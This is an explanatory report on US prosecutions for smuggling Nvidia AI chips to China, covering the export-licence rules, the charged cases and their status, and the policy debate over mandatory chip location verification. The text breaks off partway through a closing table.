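# US AI chip smuggling prosecutions and the case for location verification

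## How the United States controls AI chip exports and what location verification adds

Export controls are laws that bar certain goods from leaving a country, or from reaching certain buyers abroad, without the government's permission. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to keep those chips out of China. From August 2025 the Justice Department charged several groups of people with smuggling such chips, made by the American company Nvidia, to China, mostly in 2024 and 2025. Members of Congress and think tanks cited the cases as evidence that the government needs location verification, a way to find out where a chip is after it has left the country. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make location verification compulsory. In early December 2026 the bill was not yet law, but congressional leaders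 had cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

### The licence rule and the chips it covers

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers developed for computer graphics but which also suit the arithmetic of AI. Developers train large AI models by linking thousands of GPUs in a data centre, so a country that cannot buy the best GPUs has to train its models more slowly or on worse hardware.

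On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, released the first rule requiring anyone sending an advanced AI chip to China to get an export licence (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). According to the Congressional Research Service, which prepares background reports for Congress, the controls are meant to preserve the American lead in chips and computing and to slow China's development of rival capabilities, including in defence and intelligence (*U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). The think tank CSIS, in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, described the first aim more bluntly, as an attempt to "choke off" China's access to the future of AI. China's government also has a policy of "military-civil fusion", under which it puts commercial technology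 to military use, so selling a chip to a civilian company does not rule out military use.

Four names recur in the court cases and the debate. The A100 is the oldest and weakest. The H100 replaced it and is several times faster at AI work. The H200 matches the H100 in processing power but has more and faster memory, which helps with large models. Blackwell is the generation that followed, and its leading chips outperform all three. BIS ranks chips chiefly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which combines how many operations a chip performs each second with the length of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation by the news site TechCrunch that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s, or roughly 16,000 per chip.

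The United States has changed its limits on which AI chips can be sold to China several times. The 2022 rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, with the speed of the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. BIS extended the controls to those chips in 2023, so Nvidia made a weaker one, the H20. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Trump administration first required a licence for the H20 and then, in August 2025, approved sales on condition that the government receive 15% of the proceeds.

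In a larger change in January 2026, BIS agreed to consider licences for China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, equates these limits roughly with the H200. Eastland reports that by December the H200 was the most advanced chip that could lawfully go to China, and that Nvidia had told investors it had stopped selling it there. Unlicensed shipments remained illegal, but in 2026 an exporter could hope to get a licence for a chip whose export to China could have brought a prison sentence in 2025.

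Whether an export needs a licence depends on its destination as much as on the chip. Until November 2026, the rules required a licence to send advanced GPUs to about 40 countries, or to sell them anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another restricted country. Neither requirement covered a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia, so an American exporter could lawfully ship it a server full of H100s without a licence. A licence became necessary only if someone then sent the server on to China.

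BIS narrowed that opening on 19 November 2026. Its new rule, described in Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Recipients headquartered in the United States remain exempt, subject to monthly reports, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also requires a licence for chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world that will rent more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies from China or another restricted country. These customers use the chips over the internet without moving them, so checking the chips' location would not detect the rental.

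### One server's route abroad

Most of these chips travel inside servers, and the licence rule covers both controlled chips and servers that contain them. Companies such as Super Micro, Dell and HPE build the servers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia or a server builder, while others buy from a distributor, usually through a reseller. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe only a few major distributors but a diffuse network of small resellers around the world.

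Suppose that in 2024 a US distributor received an order for one server from a reseller in Malaysia. The distributor first had to work out whether the sale needed a licence. If so, it had to apply to BIS, which could inspect the buyer before deciding. Otherwise, no official had to approve the sale. The distributor still had to look into "red flags", such as an order that did not match the buyer's stated needs, and it could not protect itself by avoiding awkward information.

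The exporter or its freight forwarder then had to declare the details of the shipment before the server left the country. They filed these in the Automated Export System, a government database that BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can all search. Officials at the port could open, detain or seize the crate. The database covers only goods leaving the United States, so a reseller that later ships the same server from Malaysia to another country files nothing in it.

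US officials lose sight of most servers at that point. American export law still applies to "reexports" from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a country, so a foreign reseller that sends a controlled server to China without a licence breaks the law. But BIS would need the reseller's records to find out. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the general record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep inventory logs, and that BIS's own files show how much exporters have shipped in total, not what is in a given building today. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know it intends to divert the chips.

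Diversion means moving a controlled item to a destination or user that its seller or licence did not authorise. Transshipment means routing goods through a third country. Freight companies routinely do this for legitimate reasons, but smugglers use it to hide that goods are bound for China. In the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), prosecutors in New York allege that servers assembled in the United States went first to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan and then to a company in Southeast Asia, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them on to China. On this account, the paperwork named a real buyer that did receive the servers, but falsely claimed that this buyer was the end user.

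After goods are exported, BIS can make an end-use check, an official visit to confirm that they are at the location stated in the paperwork and with the right user. Congress authorised these visits but did not require one for every shipment, and they take a lot of labour. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had difficulty inspecting even the buyers in China to whom it has granted licences.

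Inspectors who do visit can also be deceived. The New York prosecutors allege that one defendant and a broker prepared a warehouse for a Commerce Department inspection by using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, then setting out non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. If that is true, an inspector who checked the stickers against a list could have found that every serial number matched.

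The chip's last stop is a data centre, where technicians install the server and connect it to a network. The chip could then in principle report its own location, but no American rule in force in early December 2026 required it to. *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an AI Frontiers article, quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, as saying that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export. In at least one exception, American authorities secretly placed tracking devices in selected shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to an August 2025 Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This works only if investigators already suspect a shipment.

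### Who enforces the rules, and what counts as a crime

BIS writes the export rules, decides on licences, conducts inspections and imposes civil penalties. Its agents also investigate crimes and may execute warrants and make arrests, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. The two work together. In a Florida case that the department announced in *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), for example, BIS investigated alongside the homeland security and defence investigative services, and federal prosecutors in Florida and Washington took the case to court.

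Both kinds of penalty are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, whose enforcement provisions appear in the U.S. Code under *§ 4819. Penalties*. The Act makes it illegal to violate any export regulation or licence condition, or to attempt, conspire or help to do so. It also forbids lying to the government in an export document, and buying, selling, moving or financing an item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A broker, financier or buyer can therefore break the law without handling the chips.

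BIS must give notice and the chance of a hearing before imposing a civil penalty, but the clause contains no intent requirement. The maximum fine is the greater of $300,000, adjusted each year for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For a $10 million order, the maximum would be $20 million. BIS can also revoke a company's licences or bar it from exporting.

The criminal clause applies only to someone who acts "willfully". Courts have generally taken this to mean that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. An exporter who misreads the rules or is deceived by a customer may owe a civil fine but has not committed this crime. The maximum penalty for a willful violation is a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. Prosecutors often add charges such as smuggling or money laundering, which carry their own maximum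 penalties.

Prosecutors look for evidence that a defendant acted wilfully. A server discovered in Shenzhen proves that somebody moved it, but not whether the manufacturer, the distributor or the first buyer knew where it was going. In the Florida case, the government therefore alleged both that GPUs had gone to China and that the defendants knew they needed licences and lied about the destination. Defendants abroad are also harder to bring to trial, because prosecutors can indict them but normally have to wait for their arrest or extradition. One of the three men charged in New York was still a fugitive when the department announced the case.

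### What location verification means

Location verification is any method of confirming where an exported chip is. Emily Tavenner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology uses the term this broadly in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). Much of the public argument concerns chips that report their own position, but on-site inspections also count. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 lists periodic on-site audits among the acceptable mechanisms (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

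Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of a range of methods. They rate tracing a chip through invoices and shipping records lowest, because people can forge documents. Live video tours of a data centre rank in the middle, because an operator might stage the scene or fake the footage with AI. Visits in person rate as highly effective but costly. They also rate highly the untried idea of picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy. Someone who had already moved the chips to China would struggle to meet that deadline. The debate centres on delay-based location verification, in which a trusted server times a chip's signed reply to a message to work out the farthest away the chip could be.

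Location verification would mainly add routine information about chips after export, when BIS now depends on visits, tips and the occasional hidden tracker. A timing check works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it would not track a server through a port or show what is in a warehouse. An inspector can check a warehouse, but sees only what is there on the day of the visit.

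Location verification is also separate from the ability to switch a chip off. A "kill switch" would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a related feature would let a chip run only in approved places. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* likewise distinguishes methods that show where a chip has gone from methods that restrict where it can operate. The two issues became linked in 2025, when Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's products and the company replied that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that delay-based verification needs neither feature and that the Chip Security Act does not call for them. According to Transformer, Nvidia worries that foreign customers may distrust any chip that reports to the American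 government, whatever the chip can do. With location verification alone, a diverted chip would keep running in China after the check exposed it, and investigators would still have to find out who sent it there.

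## What prosecutors charged and what has been proved

Between August 2025 and October 2026, federal prosecutors brought six cases over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. The Justice and Commerce departments count 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The six cases reach that total if a Texas company is counted along with the 16 people charged. At least three of the 17 have pleaded guilty: the company, its owner, and a Taiwanese broker in the New York case. Most of the other allegations have not been proved.

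A criminal case can open with a complaint, in which an investigator swears to enough evidence to justify an arrest. An indictment comes from a grand jury, a panel of citizens that normally hears only the prosecution's side. Both are accusations, and establishing guilt takes a trial or a guilty plea. A plea convicts only the defendant who enters it.

### The first charges, in California and Florida

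The earliest of the six cases concerns Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, two Chinese nationals arrested in California in August 2025. Prosecutors accuse them of sending Nvidia chips worth millions of dollars, including hundreds of H100s, to China without licences between October 2022 and July 2025. According to The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips*, the pair ran ALX Solutions, a company they founded shortly after the first export rule came out. It made more than 20 shipments that officially went to freight companies, and some of the goods travelled through Singapore and Malaysia. Freight companies do not run the servers they move, so paperwork that names one as the recipient does not identify the real user.

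Agents searched the ALX office and seized both defendants' phones about a week before the US Department of Justice announced the arrests. The department alleges that the phones contained messages about shipping controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade the law. The department had announced only arrests on a complaint, although The Decoder described the two as "on trial".

On 19 November 2025 agents arrested four more people, in Florida, Alabama and California. The Justice Department alleges that two of them, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, used a Tampa company called Janford Realtor as a front for buying GPUs. The company never took part in a property deal. Brian Raymond, who owned an electronics business in Huntsville, Alabama, allegedly supplied the chips. Fortune (2025) describes his firm as a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs, and Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with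 smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* identifies it as Bitworks. The fourth defendant, Jing Chen, was living in Tampa on a student visa.

Bitworks acquired its hardware legally, according to Tom's Hardware. A distributor in Alabama needs no export licence to sell an H100 to a company in Florida, so the case against Raymond depends heavily on whether he knew that the buyer meant to export the chips unlawfully. Prosecutors say that all four defendants knew about the licence requirement, that none applied for one, and that the group drew up fake contracts.

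The indictment covers four shipments routed through Malaysia and Thailand. The first two allegedly took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which consisted of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. If the allegations are right, the chips that got through were the oldest of the controlled models and much less powerful than those that agents stopped. The department did not explain in its announcement how agents learned of the shipments.

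The announcement does not give the chips' value either. It lists $3.89 million in wire transfers that the group received from China to pay for the scheme. Tom's Hardware treated this as the total value of the transactions, but the two amounts can differ because a front company can receive money for goods it has not yet bought and can buy goods with money from elsewhere.

Prosecutors charged all four defendants with conspiracy. Ho also faces four counts of violating the Export Control Reform Act, three of smuggling and nine of money laundering. Raymond faces two export counts, one smuggling count and seven money laundering counts, and Li and Chen each face one export count and one smuggling count. A year after the arrests, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) still presented the Tampa case as allegations and reported no plea or verdict for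 any defendant.

### Operation Gatekeeper

The first known guilty pleas came from Texas. Alan Hao Hsu, a naturalised American living near Houston, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The court papers stayed sealed until 8 December, when prosecutors in Houston announced the pleas together with charges against two other men. The prosecutors called the investigation Operation Gatekeeper.

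Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, which draws on the court documents, puts the total at more than 7,000 GPUs. Companies in China sent Hsu business leads, and used shell companies and other transactions to send him the money for the chips. He bought them by falsely claiming he would resell them lawfully to customers in the United States, Malaysia and Thailand. The chips instead went to China and Hong Kong under falsified bills of lading, which are a carrier's records of what it is transporting.

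Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources" (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). According to Dennis, Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and labelled them "adapter modules" and "computer servers" for shipping. The supplier is not among the defendants.

The $160 million figure combines completed and attempted exports, so it is uncertain how much reached China. Prosecutors say that some of the GPUs arrived. They also say that the operation as a whole seized more than $50 million worth of GPUs, but they do not say how many of those were Hsu's, so subtracting the seizures from the $160 million would not give the amount delivered. Hsu and his company also received a separate sum of more than $50 million in transfers originating in China. The money reached them through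 bank accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore, according to CyberScoop.

The two men charged in December, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, are accused of conspiring separately with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. Gong owned a technology company in New York. His alleged partners obtained GPUs through straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for someone else, and told sellers that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. Workers at several American warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones bearing the name SANDKYAN, a company that did not exist. The export paperwork described the contents as generic computer parts.

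Yuan ran an IT services company in Virginia, the American subsidiary of a large firm in Beijing. Prosecutors allege that he recruited people to inspect the relabelled GPUs for the Hong Kong company and agreed to tell them not to mention China. After federal authorities detained some of the equipment, he allegedly joined discussions about what story would get it released.

Operation Gatekeeper also provides the fullest account of how agents uncovered a scheme. In February 2025, according to CyberScoop, BIS investigators seized a shipment of GPU baseboards (circuit boards that hold several GPUs inside a server) in Atlanta because its shipping information was wrong. Agents later visited a New Jersey warehouse managed by Gong's company, where an undercover agent watched employees apply the SANDKYAN labels. One employee told investigators that Gong sent instructions through an encrypted group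 chat and that workers were paid in cash. Agents made both discoveries in the United States, before the goods had left.

Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, the maximum for smuggling. A willful violation of the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20. He stayed free on bond, with sentencing set for 18 February 2026. He could also lose his citizenship and be deported, according to his plea agreement. Hao Global faced probation and a fine of up to twice its gains. Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston when The Wire China reported on the case. Yuan could receive up to 20 years and Gong up to ten.

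### The Supermicro servers

The New York case is the largest of the six, and two of its three defendants were managers at a leading server maker. The March 2026 indictment does not name the company, but it is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), which has since cut ties with all three. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company in 1993, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was general manager of its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

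According to the Justice Department, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer had to approve each allocation internally, so the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user. The servers went through Taiwan to Company-1, and a logistics firm repacked them for shipment to China. None of the parties had a licence to send them there. The servers contained H100s, H200s and Blackwell-generation B200s.

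Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers, about a fifth of that total, went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

News reports often conflate these two figures. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a conspiracy to divert about $2.5 billion in technology, while Dennis treats $510 million as the amount that Company-1 forwarded. In the department's account, Company-1 bought $2.5 billion in technology, and $510 million is the minimum it forwarded in a few weeks. The department's announcement does not give a total for what reached China, which could lie anywhere between the two figures.

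According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Company-1's payments passed through banks in New York, which gives Manhattan prosecutors a connection to sales made mostly in Asia.

### The staged inspections

Because the manufacturer's compliance team could ask to see the diverted servers, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working physical replicas, at the places where Company-1 claimed to be storing its purchases.

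The manufacturer conducted an audit in August 2025, three months after the $510 million in shipments. Its compliance team counted 2,107 servers, but prosecutors allege that the real ones had already gone to China. EconoTimes reports, citing the indictment, that one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

In December the Commerce Department sent an officer to check the same purchases. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared some of the August dummies for the visit by unpacking them, using a hair dryer to switch the serial-number stickers, and repacking them in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded this, on 18 December 2025 according to EconoTimes. During the inspection Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at a law firm representing the buyer and gave the officer false answers.

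The August audit evidently went as planned, since the compliance team recorded the dummies as servers. The outcome of the December audit is less clear. The department describes it only as "an attempt to pass" the inspection, and agents arrested Liaw and Sun three months later.

Besides the footage, the government has messages from encrypted apps in which the defendants, Company-1's executives and the brokers allegedly discussed how many servers to order, where in China to send them, and how to hide the scheme from the compliance team and the American authorities. The department has described the evidence of concealment in some detail, but did not explain in its announcement what first led investigators to Company-1.

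Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment had contained only the first three charges. EconoTimes reports that his plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. It dates the agreement to 12 November, five weeks after the hearing. Sun is under home detention in New York and awaits sentencing on 8 September 2027.

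Sun's guilty plea establishes that he took part in a criminal conspiracy to get servers to China, but not the role of anyone else. Liaw pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027, while Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Sun could become an important witness against Liaw, but the defence could challenge his credibility by pointing out that he stands to gain a lighter sentence.

Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. In August 2026, Super Micro said an independent review had found that its current senior management did not know about the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. This is the company's account of a review of itself, and the finding does not cover Liaw, who had already left the board. Prosecutors have sent Nvidia subpoenas for information about the Super Micro servers. The Straits Times' *US Department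 of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the government regards Nvidia as a witness, not a target.

### Two further cases, and one in Taiwan

On 25 March 2026, within a week of the Supermicro arrests, the Justice Department announced charges against Zheng, Kelly and English, a Chinese national and two American citizens. NTD's *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged With Conspiring to Smuggle AI* (2026) reports that the three allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of servers containing controlled chips from a California company and send them to China through Thailand. The charge is conspiracy, so the government does not have to prove that any chips reached China.

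In the most recent and much larger case, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company in the San Gabriel Valley near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026 on a three-count indictment. The US Department of Justice accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle more than $300 million in servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Dennis names the company as Earthmade Computer and reports that $176 million moved through wire payments. Uko reports that the shipments went through Malaysia and Singapore (*California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026).

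In the Lui case, a customs official might have had little evidence of smuggling. The shipping papers named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and according to EconoTimes they appeared valid when the goods left the United States, because neither destination required a licence at the time. In Texas, an agent who opened a box could see that the contents did not match the label, but a box of Lui's servers could have matched its description, with only the destination false.

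The allegation about the buyer is also unusual. Roman Rozhavsky of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) said that Lui "allegedly sold the Chinese government" hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology, while prosecutors in the Supermicro case refer only to customers in China. If prosecutors prove Rozhavsky's claim, they can point to a direct sale to the Chinese state instead of having to argue that a commercial buyer might have passed the chips on.

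In August 2026, Taiwan's Keelung District Prosecutors Office indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers containing B300s, a more recent Blackwell chip, had entered China. The case falls under Taiwanese law, and American agencies do not count it in their total of six.

### Why the charges cluster after August 2025

The licence rule dates from October 2022, but the charges begin almost three years later. One reason is that the shipments came late. The Florida indictment alleges a conspiracy starting in September 2023, but the first chips did not leave until October 2024. Hsu's exports began the same month. AsiaOne dates the start of the Supermicro scheme to around October 2023, but the purchases prosecutors describe fall in 2024 and 2025. The one diversion for which they give both a value and dates took place in the spring of 2025.

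The authorities moved fairly quickly after the shipments. About 13 months passed between the first Florida export and the arrests, 12 between the start of Hsu's exports and his plea, and 10 or 11 between the spring 2025 diversions and the arrests of Liaw and Sun. The Geng and Yang complaint is the exception, since it covers conduct going back to the month the rule came out. The absence of other charges for 2022 and 2023 could mean that there was little smuggling then, or that investigators did not find it.

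Sealed court papers also make the order of events confusing. Hsu had already pleaded guilty when agents arrested the Florida group in November 2025, but the public learned of his plea only in December. The Supermicro dummies were shown to the Commerce Department later that month, about ten days after Houston prosecutors announced the Texas case.

Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) presents the Hsu case as the first of its kind, while KEDT (2025) calls it a "purported first-of-its-kind case". It may well have produced the first conviction, but it was not the first prosecution, because the arrests of Geng and Yang and of the Florida group were already public. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* makes the narrower claim that the pleas were the first convictions under a new federal initiative.

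None of these reports mentions an earlier American prosecution for smuggling AI chips to China, but there may have been one. The official count of six investigations covers only the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, so it would not include a case from the previous two years.

The rules changed while the cases were under way. On the day Houston prosecutors announced Hsu's plea, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to China. The change did not help the defendants. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council official, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department still had an obligation to prosecute "violations of the laws as they existed".

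### Allegations, admissions and verdicts

By early December 2026, the public record supported firm statements about at least three defendants: Hsu, Hao Global and Sun. EconoTimes wrote on 1 December that the records of the five cases it examined included "guilty pleas, judgments and one decision excluding key evidence", but it did not say who the judgments were against or in which case evidence was excluded. Federal courts enter a judgment after sentencing whether the defendant pleaded guilty or was convicted at trial, so the mention of judgments does not show that any jury had reached a verdict. One of the judgments could be Hsu's, given his February sentencing date.

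Hsu's plea covers at least $160 million in chips but gives no separate figure for those that reached China. Sun admitted to four conspiracies, none of which requires the government to prove a dollar amount. The $2.5 billion and $510 million figures therefore remain prosecutors' allegations against Liaw and Chang.

The values in the table should not be added together. Dennis adds up four of the cases to get roughly $974 million, but that total combines wire transfers in Florida, attempted exports in Texas and a few weeks of shipments in New York.

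| Case | Alleged | Admitted | Proved at trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Yang, California, August 2025 | Hundreds of H100s sent to China; more than 20 shipments, some through Singapore and Malaysia | No plea identified | No verdict identified |
| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen, Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s sent to China through Malaysia and Thailand; ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 H200s stopped | No plea identified | No verdict identified |
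| Hsu and Hao Global, Texas, unsealed December 2025 | The same conduct as they admitted | At least $160 million in H100s and H200s exported or attempted, under false paperwork | No trial needed; both convicted on their pleas, sentences not identified |
| Gong and Yuan, Texas, December 2025 | GPUs relabelled SANDKYAN for export to China and Hong Kong; false stories prepared for the authorities | Nothing; both pleaded not guilty | No verdict identified |
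| Liaw, Chang and Sun, New York, March 2026 | $2.5 billion in servers bought; at least $510 million diverted in weeks; dummy servers staged for two inspections | Sun admitted four conspiracies; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is at large | Nothing against Liaw or Chang; Sun convicted on his plea, sentencing due September 2027 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English, March 2026 | Plan to buy servers worth millions of dollars and send them to China through Thailand | No plea identified | No verdict identified |
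| Lui, California, October 2026 | More than $300 million in servers sent to China through Malaysia and Singapore | No plea identified | No verdict identified |

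## How lawmakers and think tanks argued from the cases to a mandate

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, about three months before the first arrests. They soon used the prosecutions to argue for location verification, although they did not get the idea from those cases.

### Moolenaar's two statements

John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, helped introduce the bipartisan Chip Security Act. On 20 November 2025, the day the Justice Department announced the Florida arrests, he called the indictment "the latest example" of China flouting American export controls and said the bill was "urgently needed" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2025). He said it would require location verification "to prevent our chips from being smuggled to our adversaries". He did not explain how this requirement would have changed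 the Florida case, in which agents stopped two of the four shipments without location verification.

Moolenaar said that the Justice Department had indicted "three Chinese nationals", but the department said it had charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals. The mistake seems to have come from an ABC News report, *3 Chinese nationals charged with smuggling Nvidia, HP chips to China* (Barr, 2025), which described the group as three Chinese nationals and one American. Moolenaar quoted words identical to Barr's. Barr had apparently counted Hon Ning Ho, a US citizen born in Hong Kong, as Chinese, and Moolenaar then left out the remaining American.

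Location verification would work the same way whatever the smugglers' nationality. But the omitted American, Brian Raymond, was the Alabama distributor who allegedly supplied the chips. Leaving him out makes the case look like something Chinese nationals did to the United States, so tracking the chips seems the obvious response. A reader who knew of his alleged role might just as well ask for stricter checks on distributors.

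Moolenaar discussed the Supermicro case on 16 April 2026, at a hearing on China's efforts to obtain American AI technology. In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026), he called it a "$2.5 billion chip smuggling case", although that figure covers everything Company-1 bought. He described the hair dryer and the fake servers, and cited smuggling estimates ranging from tens of thousands of chips to several hundred thousand. He asked for legislation, but named neither the Chip Security Act nor location verification. He also discussed chipmaking tools, cloud rental and the copying of American AI models, so he was using the case as evidence for tighter controls in general.

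### The sponsors' letter to the Commerce Department

Two other sponsors, Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan, linked the cases to a mandate more directly. On 20 March 2026, the day after prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment, they wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the smugglers' methods of concealment "show the need for more modern, creative solutions" (Senator Tom Cotton's office, 2026). They suggested location verification as one such solution and asked Lutnick to start requiring technical safeguards before the bill passed.

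Cotton and Huizenga listed the Texas, Florida and New York cases, a prosecution in Singapore, and the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had imported over $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. They also cited an unnamed US official's claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips, and quoted two Commerce Department officials, including Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who feared that the smuggling his agency catches is "just the tip of the iceberg". They referred to "the perpetrators" in the New York case, although the Texas case was the only American one that had produced a guilty plea by then.

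The two men conceded that "no tool is foolproof". Huizenga had promised much more a month earlier. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026), he said that with the bill "we can be confident that DeepSeek can never again use the black market". He relied on a Reuters report about DeepSeek and a Financial Times report that smugglers had taken over $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months, and he named none of the prosecutions.

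### Think tanks and advocacy groups

Outside Congress, some people either cited the prosecutions or asked for location verification, but not both. Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, discussed the New York, Florida and Texas cases in *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) but did not mention location verification. He wanted stronger due-diligence laws, limits on Chinese firms' purchases of American chips even inside the United States, and more money for BIS. He also got some of the New York case wrong, putting the spring 2025 shipments at $150 million instead of $510 million and saying the dummy servers were in American warehouses.

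Five days later FDD Action, an advocacy group linked to the think tank, urged a House committee to vote for the Chip Security Act. The group's *Action Alert* (2026) cited the Reuters and Financial Times reports and an investigation of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, but not the Supermicro indictment. It argued that BIS "cannot keep up with diversion on this scale without technological solutions".

At the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Dorsey (2026) argued for a mandate in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. She wrote of exported chips that "we have no idea where they go". She answered the denials of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, by pointing to "the $2.5 billion made from smuggled chip sales", and said that the Justice Department had "already confirmed" the threat to national security. She too treated all of Company-1's purchases as smuggled, and nobody in the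 New York case had pleaded guilty when she wrote in May 2026.

In *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group concerned with the risks of AI, used estimates and statements by officials. It put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at 140,000. The one guilty plea it described involved an American company's software, not smuggled GPUs.

The think tank CSIS accepted much of the same evidence and rejected the mandate. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it agreed that diversion had "exposed the limits of traditional export controls", but argued that "hardware mandates cannot replace intelligence-driven enforcement". It recommended more BIS staff, officials posted to transshipment hubs, more rigorous checks overseas, and an independent technical review before the government imposed any requirement on chips.

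| Who | Prosecutions cited | Press reports and estimates cited | Official or intelligence claims cited | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moolenaar, November 2025 | Florida | News coverage of the indictment | None | Chip Security Act |
| Huizenga, February 2026 | None | Reuters; Financial Times | A general's testimony that China seeks AI chips for weapons | Chip Security Act and a larger BIS budget |
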